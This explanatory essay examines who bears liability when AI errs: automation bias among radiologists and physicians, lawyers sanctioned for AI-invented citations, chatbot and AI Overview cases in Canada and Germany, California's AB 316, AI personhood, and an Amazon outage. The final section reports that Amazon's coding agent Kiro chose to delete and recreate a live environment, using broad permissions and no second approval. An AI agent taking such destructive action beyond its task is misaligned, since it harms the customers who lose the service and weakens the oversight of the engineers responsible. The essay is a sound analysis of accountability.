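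Doctors also struggle with faulty advice in text. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors did significantly worse. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so such training is not enough protection.

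In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the best trials favour AI for detection tasks. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies, and experiments on automation bias deliberately include many AI errors. This evidence does not mean that hospitals should stop using AI, because a system that is rarely wrong can save lives overall even if it badly misleads its users on a few scans.

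### The safest choice for the radiologist

A numerical example illustrates the conflict between legal safety and good medicine. Suppose an AI system with the error rates disclosed to the mock jurors reads 1,000 brain scans. It flags 100, of which 50 show a bleed and 50 are false alarms. It passes the other 900 as normal, but nine of them also show a bleed.

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit can accept all 100 flags so that she never has to explain why she overruled a correct warning. Fifty healthy patients will then have unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the mock jury experiments, told Penn State that such follow-up causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

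The nine missed bleeds are more worrying. If she misses them too, the mock jury results suggest she will be no worse off legally than if she had worked without AI. Yet these are the scans on which the AI is most likely to make her miss something she would otherwise have seen. Fear of liability gives her a strong reason to accept the AI's flags but no extra reason to search the scans it didn't flag.

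A radiologist has more control than the typical victim of a moral crumple zone, since she can examine the scan and disagree with the AI. But the hospital decides how many scans she must read in an hour and when the AI's result appears on her screen. The vendor can change how readily the software flags a scan, and the eye-tracking study recommends that vendors prioritise reducing missed cancers. It also warns against adding more prompts, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. These aims conflict, and every extra flag gives the radiologist another result that she must either accept or overrule on the record.

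The hospital partly decides what goes into that record. The reader study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* examined whether it matters if AI results stay in a patient's file, but its participants knew that no lawyer would obtain them. Deleting the results would remove evidence that a radiologist ignored a correct warning or followed a wrong one, and would make the vendor's mistakes harder to trace.

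### Would the remedies work?

Having the radiologist read each scan before and after seeing the AI's result is the remedy with the most direct support from mock jurors. It might also reduce automation bias, because she forms her own view first. But reading each scan twice takes more time. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading took less labour than having two radiologists read each mammogram, and a hospital that required two readings of every scan would lose some of that saving. In a suspected stroke, a second reading could also delay treatment. A hospital might instead ask the radiologist to record a brief opinion before the AI's result appears, but nobody has tested whether jurors would give her the same credit for it.

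Disclosing error rates is cheaper and may help doctors as well as jurors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations that were seriously wrong in half of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the general accuracy figure, which most resembles what the mock jurors heard.

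A vendor's figure may also be wrong for a particular hospital. Sánchez cites an AI system for detecting sepsis that performed poorly when outsiders tested it after hospitals had started using it. Even an accurate figure could hurt the radiologist. The mock jurors heard that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, which makes overruling one sound reasonable. If only 5% were false alarms, overruling one would probably sound unreasonable, so improvements to the vendor's product would weaken her legal position.

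The remaining proposal is to make hospitals and vendors share the liability. AJMC mentions aviation, where fault for an automation failure may fall on pilots, systems and manufacturers, as a model. The case for sharing liability is strong because the hospital chooses the product and the workflow, the vendor knows most about the software's weaknesses, and both can fix a problem for thousands of patients at once. If neither pays when things go wrong, each has less reason to fix them.

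Patients may not welcome the use of AI to read scans if it leaves them unsure whom to hold responsible. In the interviews reported in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it". The physicians agreed that responsibility stayed with them, but said they did not control how the systems work. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

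Doctors may also be less careful if they think someone else is responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change their diagnosis. Those who had read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% of the final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the shared-responsibility group's confidence was a significantly worse guide to whether they were right.

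Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility did not help either. They got 59.6% right, almost the same as the control group. On this evidence, a general statement of accountability does very little, although Dratsch had suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. The physicians who did best, with 71.7% correct, were reminded of their responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. Each group had only 24 people, and such reminders might lose their effect once doctors had seen hundreds of them.

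The experiment is a stronger reason for hospitals to be careful about what they tell their doctors than it is for leaving unchanged who pays. A court could make a hospital and a vendor contribute to the damages without anyone telling the radiologist that she can relax. But Sheppard suspects that software companies will get better at protecting themselves from liability, which would leave the hospital as the party most likely to share the cost.

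## Lawyers who file citations invented by AI

When a lawyer cites a case that an AI system invented, courts in the United States and England hold the lawyer responsible and do not let her pass the blame to the software, a junior colleague or the vendor. Citing a nonexistent case is a clear error, whereas doctors can disagree about whether a radiologist should have seen a small bleed.

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. A language model predicts which words are likely to come next, so it can invent a case with a convincing name, reference number and quotation, an error called a hallucination. If a lawyer files it, the other side wastes time looking for the case, and a judge who trusts it may get the law wrong.

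### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to sign the documents she files. By signing, she certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and believes the legal arguments have a proper basis. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate, because the document cannot go to the court without her approval.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a judge could penalise only the individual who had signed a filing, not the law firm. A later ruling by the Court described the signer's duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The signer may let a trainee or a program do the research but still answers for the result. Since a 1993 amendment, firms normally share the penalty, but the duty is still personal.

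The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing ethical duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of 2024. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. It also says the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task, so each firm has to decide how much is enough.

### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

In the first well-known case, passenger Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on an international flight. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that Mata's original lawyer could not practise in the federal court, so a colleague became the lawyer of record while the original lawyer kept writing the briefs. One brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyer got summaries from ChatGPT and filed those.

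In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, S.D.N.Y. 2023). He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. His order relied on the "gatekeeping role" that existing rules gave lawyers.

England's High Court took a similar position two years later in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a pupil (trainee) barrister representing a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. When the council asked for copies of the cases, the law centre that had hired her sent a reply she had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law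 centre to pay £2,000 each.

She denied using AI to do her research, and that judge could not tell whether she had. In the High Court's view, she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it, and both would be contempt of court. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and partly because, in a case against her alone, it could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her.

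In the other case, a solicitor pursuing an £89.4 million claim relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fakes was attributed to the judge hearing the application. The client apologised and tried to take the blame, but the High Court held that the client's errors did not excuse the solicitor. It said that lawyers who rely on AI research are responsible for it, just as they are when they rely on the work of a trainee.

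This rule is easier to enforce than the ones in the Tesla and Workday cases because the main evidence is the filing, which the court and the other side already have. Nobody has to recover deleted data or inspect the vendor's software, and the court doesn't have to establish that AI was involved. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two fictitious cases in her brief, although she said she had not used generative AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court made no finding on where the cases came from, because lawyers must verify their citations either way.

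### Penalties in 2026

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The largest US penalty Vaquill found for a lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where a judge issued orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The fake cases had been deleted from the filing but the statements of law they supposedly supported remained, which the judge called a cover-up.

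The courts' reasons suggest that judges often punish lawyers more for lying about the error than for making it. The judges in *Lnu* wrote that the lawyers might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the brief. In an earlier case, a Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern and was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

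The penalties are uneven, however. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous or hallucinated citations and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

### Firms, supervisors and vendors

Courts sometimes scrutinise people other than the lawyer who signed the document. The High Court referred the law centre's supervising solicitor to his regulator because he had done too little after the council's warning. It also asked the barrister's regulator to consider whether those responsible for her training had supervised her properly. In future cases it expects to ask whether managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers have taken practical steps to prevent the misuse of AI.

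The same court cleared a paralegal whose "cosmetic errors" email had made her appear to be at fault. Internal emails and notes showed that she had followed the supervising solicitor's instructions, but the court saw them only because the client gave up his right to keep them confidential. The barrister had deleted her own list of cases after a senior colleague advised her to use a proper legal search engine. A fake citation is easy to prove, but deciding which member of a team was careless still depends on private records.

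American courts have also acted against firms. In *Mata* the firm shared the penalty with its two lawyers, and in *Lnu* the court required the firm to certify its filings for two years. A judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third was the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility. He had the same duty as the other two, but the judge seems to have considered how little chance he had to carry it out.

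None of these courts penalised a vendor. Rule 11 covers people who sign or file documents and those responsible for them, and a software company neither signs nor files documents. Under the heading "The missing defendant", an opinion article in the Canadian legal publication National Magazine lists the lawyers and litigants whom the legal system has punished.

There is a reasonable case for holding vendors responsible too. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research finding that specialist legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin reviewed these companies' marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. A lawyer who believed the advertising might have a claim for misrepresentation, but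 would still have to answer to the court first. In a 2026 case involving CoCounsel, a tool sold to lawyers, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of hallucination remains even when a trusted company supplies the software.

### What the count shows about deterrence

Charlotin also maintains the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives a total of 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026. The US figures rose very quickly. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted all the American cases by year, and Vaquill later counted those involving lawyers:

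| Year | All US cases | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 by 27 July | 361 by 12 October |

In October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 US cases (59%), while lawyers were involved in 587 (39%). Litigants without a lawyer must also sign their filings, but they have no professional training and no licence to lose, so the argument for holding them strictly responsible is weaker.

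These figures don't show that penalties have failed to deter lawyers, because the use of AI and the effort to detect its mistakes were both growing. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI in one year, 2% of them contain a fake citation, and courts catch 5% of those briefs. The database gains 10 entries that year. A few years later, lawyers file 200,000 such briefs in a year, only 0.5% contain a fake citation, and courts catch 20% of those. The database gains 200 entries that year, although the share of briefs with a fake citation has fallen by three-quarters.

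The recent decline is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. Some of the decline may also be temporary. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, but subtracting the 2026 figures from the November total leaves about 940 cases from earlier years. So Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases after the year ended, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

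The database can't show how many fake citations nobody noticed. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and in some of those the use was alleged but never confirmed. Many entries record a warning or an order to explain, not a penalty.

### Why lawyers still fail to check

Looking up a case is free and takes a minute or two. The High Court noted that the pupil barrister could have searched the National Archives website or visited a law library. A lawyer usually has the knowledge, control and alternatives that make blame fair, so she is rarely a moral crumple zone. It is odd that lawyers so often break the clear rule that they must check their citations.

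Workload is part of the explanation. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers, though two had more than 1,000. She points to heavy caseloads, too little support and difficulty relying on colleagues' work. However, small firms dominate the American legal profession, so the 90% figure doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless than those at large firms.

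Supervision fails when each person assumes someone else has checked. The law centre relied on specialist barristers and did not verify their citations. The barrister said nobody had checked her written work, though her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision. The law centre now checks every citation a barrister gives it, which is a better safeguard than expecting an overworked beginner to notice her own mistakes.

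The penalties may also be too small or too rare to change habits. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in only 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, and the median payment was $3,000. A lawyer who saves several hours on every brief might accept a small risk of paying that, although public embarrassment and a disciplinary record can harm her much more. Much larger fines would deter some lawyers, but would most hurt the small practices that can least afford research tools and support staff.

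### Certificates and automatic checks

Some courts now want lawyers to vouch for their citations more explicitly. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. A lawyer's signature already certifies largely the same thing, and the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would sign a certificate and file invented cases anyway. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians did best when a reminder appeared at the moment they disagreed with the AI, but a form attached to every filing isn't timed to such moments.

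A certificate that discloses the use of AI would at least improve the records, since most of the US cases involving lawyers don't identify the tool. But a lawyer can't disclose AI use that she isn't aware of. The pupil barrister told the High Court that she might have used AI-generated summaries in her search results without realising what they were.

Automatic checks are more promising because they don't depend on the lawyer's honesty or memory. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. A court could run such a check on each brief it receives and return any with a citation the service can't find.

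Real cases missing from the database would cause false alarms. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) proposes making people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, which would help resolve these false alarms. But a copy doesn't prove that a case is real either. The lawyer in *Mata* filed invented extracts when the court asked for the cases.

A bigger objection is that looking up a citation catches only the crudest errors. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that a database can detect a non-existent case or a name that doesn't match its reference number. Detecting a false quotation, a wrong page number or a real case that doesn't support the argument requires the text of the decision. These subtler errors matter more as the tools improve. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle*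 (2026), a federal appeals court observed in February that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A lawyer who sees that every citation has passed an automatic check may be less inclined to read the cases, even though some of the remaining mistakes can only be found that way.

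## Air Canada and Google: blaming the chatbot or the user

Courts expect a lawyer to check what an AI system tells her before she files it. Some companies whose chatbots or AI summaries got something wrong have argued that the public should check the answers too. Others have argued that the software acted by itself, so they aren't responsible for its answers. A Canadian tribunal and two German courts have rejected these defences. No employee approved the answers in any of the three cases, so only the reader could have noticed the mistake before it did harm.

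### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months asking for a refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

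In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A company is liable for this if it owes a customer a duty of care and carelessly tells her something untrue, and she loses money by reasonably relying on it.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is Rivers's summary, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own argument. He called the argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff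 tell customers.

The airline also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers replied that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and that customers should not have to check its pages against each other.

He awarded damages of $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $20 too low because of two addition errors. The tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and at the bereavement rate they would have cost $969.48, not $979.48.

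The decision is a weak precedent. The law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 and that its decisions do not bind the courts. Air Canada also presented very little evidence. It did not describe how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on, while Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because a company might still defeat a negligence claim by proving it had tested its chatbot carefully.

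### A clinic that tried both defences

A German beauty clinic argued the same points much more thoroughly and still lost. In April 2025 its chatbot told a user that its managing directors, two doctors known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed any specialist training, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

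The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it would answer. The clinic also said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web content, which contained no false claims about the doctors. It added that people know AI makes mistakes and would read the doctors' profiles anyway.

On 12 May 2026 the court held that the chatbot was a technical means by which the clinic communicated with patients. The clinic said a vendor had built the chatbot, but as operator the clinic was still responsible for it. The clinic had shown that it controlled the chatbot when, after the complaint, it had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the word. The court ordered the clinic not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

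A successful repair shows that the clinic could control the chatbot once it knew of the problem, but not that it could have predicted the problem. That control is enough to justify an order about future conduct, but a claim for damages might depend more on what the clinic could have foreseen.

### Google's summaries about two publishers

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who searched for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, such as subscription traps and ignoring complaints. It included advice not to pay unjustified demands. It also linked the shop's owner, and a second publisher belonging to that owner, to unrelated companies. The first source cited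 was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning mentioned neither publisher.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar text.

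The publishers applied to Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), which granted an interim injunction on 28 May. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's content. German courts hold a search engine responsible for such content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

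The judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The overviews answered the user's question in new words and under new headings, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. Search engines receive lenient treatment because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot investigate every page they list. Overviews are not essential in this way, and Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone.

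The court also held that people are not excused from liability for a statement just because readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

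Google's preferred rule would have created a liability gap. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims, and Google would have had no duty to act unless the claims were obviously unlawful.

Google did not accept that the overviews had appeared, but the publishers could prove what the overviews said because someone had saved and emailed copies. The text can change from one search to the next, so anyone it harms needs to save it immediately.

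The court awarded no damages, but it barred Google from repeating most of the claims and ordered it to pay 80% of the court costs. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported on 12 June that Google would appeal and considered the errors "specific and narrow". No appeal court appears to have ruled yet. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to consider the question through the Hamm case, where the judges allowed a further appeal.

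### How far the Munich ruling reaches

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view, and cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg as well as Hamm. However, a Berlin court took a different approach on 1 June 2026, in a case where a perfume company complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks to direct people to cheaper imitations. The court held that users would understand the text as a search format based on other websites, and that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising.

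SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two rulings may be compatible, because the perfume text stayed close to its sources while the Munich text added new accusations. This is plausible, especially because using a trademark and making a false statement raise different legal questions. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's own could encourage companies to suppress too much.

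The number of searches makes this a serious concern. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews, and calculates that more than 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty overviews every second. That assumes every search produces an overview. Even if only one search in ten produced one, and one mistake in a million damaged somebody's reputation, there would be about 50,000 such cases a year.

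Google's staff could not check every overview in advance, so the company's duties after a complaint probably matter more. The Munich court did not decide whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, because Google had received complaints and still had not compared the text with its sources. But the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

### When a disclaimer might help

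A lawyer has the training to check a citation and certifies her filing by signing it. Moffatt had no such training or duty, and the publishers were not the people reading the overview. A disclaimer that users should check the output is therefore likely to work better against some claimants than others.

If Air Canada had warned customers above each chatbot reply that it could be wrong and that the bereavement page gave the official rules, relying on the chatbot would have looked less reasonable, and Moffatt might have lost. If Google had put a similar warning above its overview, some readers would have doubted the accusations, but others would still have avoided the shop, and the publishers could not have made them check.

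Users also can't tell from a general warning which answers are wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiments often followed wrong suggestions even though they could see the images, so hurried customers probably won't do better.

### The defence California has barred

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available in civil claims over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore applies to both vendors and operators. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology association TechNet as opponents.

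The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not make anyone liable automatically, and defendants keep their other defences. If Moffatt had sued in California under the new law, Air Canada's arguments would probably have fared as follows:

| Argument | Position under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The chatbot acted by itself | Barred |
| Nobody could have foreseen that answer | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
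| Moffatt would have bought the tickets anyway | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The vendor configured the chatbot badly | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
| Moffatt should have opened the link | Allowed, as evidence of Moffatt's own fault |

The foreseeability argument matters most for the responsibility gap. A company whose system has learned new behaviour can no longer blame the system, but it can still argue that no reasonable person would have predicted the behaviour. In a negligence case, that argument may have the same result as blaming the system. Vendors and operators can also blame each other. In the mortgage case, the bank could blame the vendor's name-matching and the vendor could blame the bank's four-minute reviews, but neither could blame the software.

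### Could an AI system answer for itself?

An AI system would need money of its own to pay compensation. It would also need a stable identity, so that a victim could find it and a court could tell whether an updated or copied version was still the same debtor. Penalties would deter it only if it changed its behaviour to avoid them. Air Canada's chatbot almost certainly met none of these conditions, so Moffatt would have received nothing if the tribunal had ordered the chatbot to pay the $812.02.

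These are practical obstacles, and the law has overcome similar ones for companies, which can own property and be defendants. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up. A society could then make an AI system liable to penalties without giving it a vote or first deciding whether it is conscious.

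Their main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might seize the agent's money or stop its software from running if a register or a cryptographic address identified it.

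The comparison works better for compensation than for deterrence. Seizing a ship puts pressure on the owner, who wants it back. An ownerless agent has no one to pressure in this way, so a penalty would change its behaviour only if its design made it avoid losses.

Personhood could also shield companies that would otherwise be liable. Suppose a trading firm registers an agent as a legal person and gives it $50,000, and the agent manipulates a market, causing $2 million in losses. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 2.5% of their losses and the firm keeps what it has already earned from the agent's trades. The law could require insurance or keep the firm liable as well. But if the firm remains fully liable, making the agent a person adds little for the victims. The case for personhood is therefore much stronger when the agent has no owner or nobody can identify one. But an agent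 set up to hide its owner is unlikely to keep its money where a court can reach it.

### Treating the AI as the company's agent

Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for the person or organisation that deploys it. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its employees write, and it is bound by contracts its human agents sign. Schneier warns that if using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software even when the software made more mistakes.

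Schneier's principle gives a clear answer in Moffatt's case, but the analogy with employees is imperfect. When an employee carelessly injures someone, a court can compare her conduct with that of a reasonable person in her job, and then make the employer pay. Software owes no duty of care, so the court must either judge whether the company was careless in using it or hold the company liable without fault. The principle doesn't settle which approach the court should take. It also differs from the agent theory in the Workday case, where the alleged agent is a vendor that can itself pay damages.

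It can also be unclear who deployed the agent. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that shop on people's behalf, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer doesn't want. If the customer counts as the deployer because she switched the agent on and told it what to buy, Schneier's principle would make her pay for the mistake, although Visa and OpenAI are much better placed to prevent it.

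## The Amazon outage: permissions and approval for coding agents

In December 2025 one of Amazon's online services failed after engineers let the company's own AI agent work on it. Amazon built and deployed the agent, ran the service and employed the engineers, so the dispute is over which part of Amazon was at fault. It has taken place in the press, not in court.

### What happened in December

The agent, Kiro, plans and makes changes to code and computer systems by itself. Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses Kiro and sells it by subscription. The outage took down AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. It affected one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China.

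The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The technology news site GeekWire compared the two accounts, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds what employees said about permissions:

| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
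| What Kiro did | It chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | No comment on the deletion |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to approve the change, as would be normal | Kiro asks the user for authorisation by default |
| Other incidents | At least one more in recent months | One more, but outside AWS |

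An environment is the set of servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is an ordinary way to repair a test system, but rebuilding a live one cuts customers off from the service until the work is finished. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so this central claim still rests on anonymous employees' accounts. Amazon did call the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial applied only to AWS.

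The harm was small. Amazon says no customer even asked about the interruption.

### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that an account can take on) that allowed more than expected. In Amazon's view, AI's involvement was a coincidence, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

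Both descriptions can be true. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the broad permissions, and the permissions would have done no harm that day if someone had been supervising Kiro, so the permissions and the lack of supervision were both causes in Porter and colleagues' sense. The descriptions differ in who has to fix the problem. If the cause was a misconfigured role, the people who manage access should narrow it. If the cause was unsupervised use of an agent, the fix falls to the managers who decide how engineers may use Kiro, and perhaps to the team that designs it.

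Amazon's comparison with a manual command is only partly convincing. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but she would probably have known that customers were using it and looked for another solution. Companies often give experienced staff more access than they need and trust them not to misuse it. This practice becomes dangerous when an agent gets the same access but lacks their judgement.

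The term "user error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer used the role, but someone else may have configured its permissions. If she did not know what the role allowed, blaming her could be an example of the moral crumple zone. Amazon went beyond correcting a user by making peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems.

Amazon had conflicting interests. As the vendor, it had a commercial reason to say that Kiro was not at fault. As the operator, it was responsible for the permissions. As the employer, it had encouraged engineers to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders set a target of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. An outside customer with the same outage would have had good reason to question the vendor's explanation and ask for the logs. Here, Amazon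 held all the records, and outsiders learned of the alleged deletion only because employees talked to a journalist.

### The retail outages in March

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS, had four high-severity incidents in a week. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March, when the site showed wrong delivery times, and 6.3 million on 5 March.

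The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Amazon denied this. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a further dispute over a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed the phrase before the meeting. The removal may simply have corrected a mistake, but an outsider who saw only the final version would not have known that anyone inside Amazon had suspected AI of contributing.

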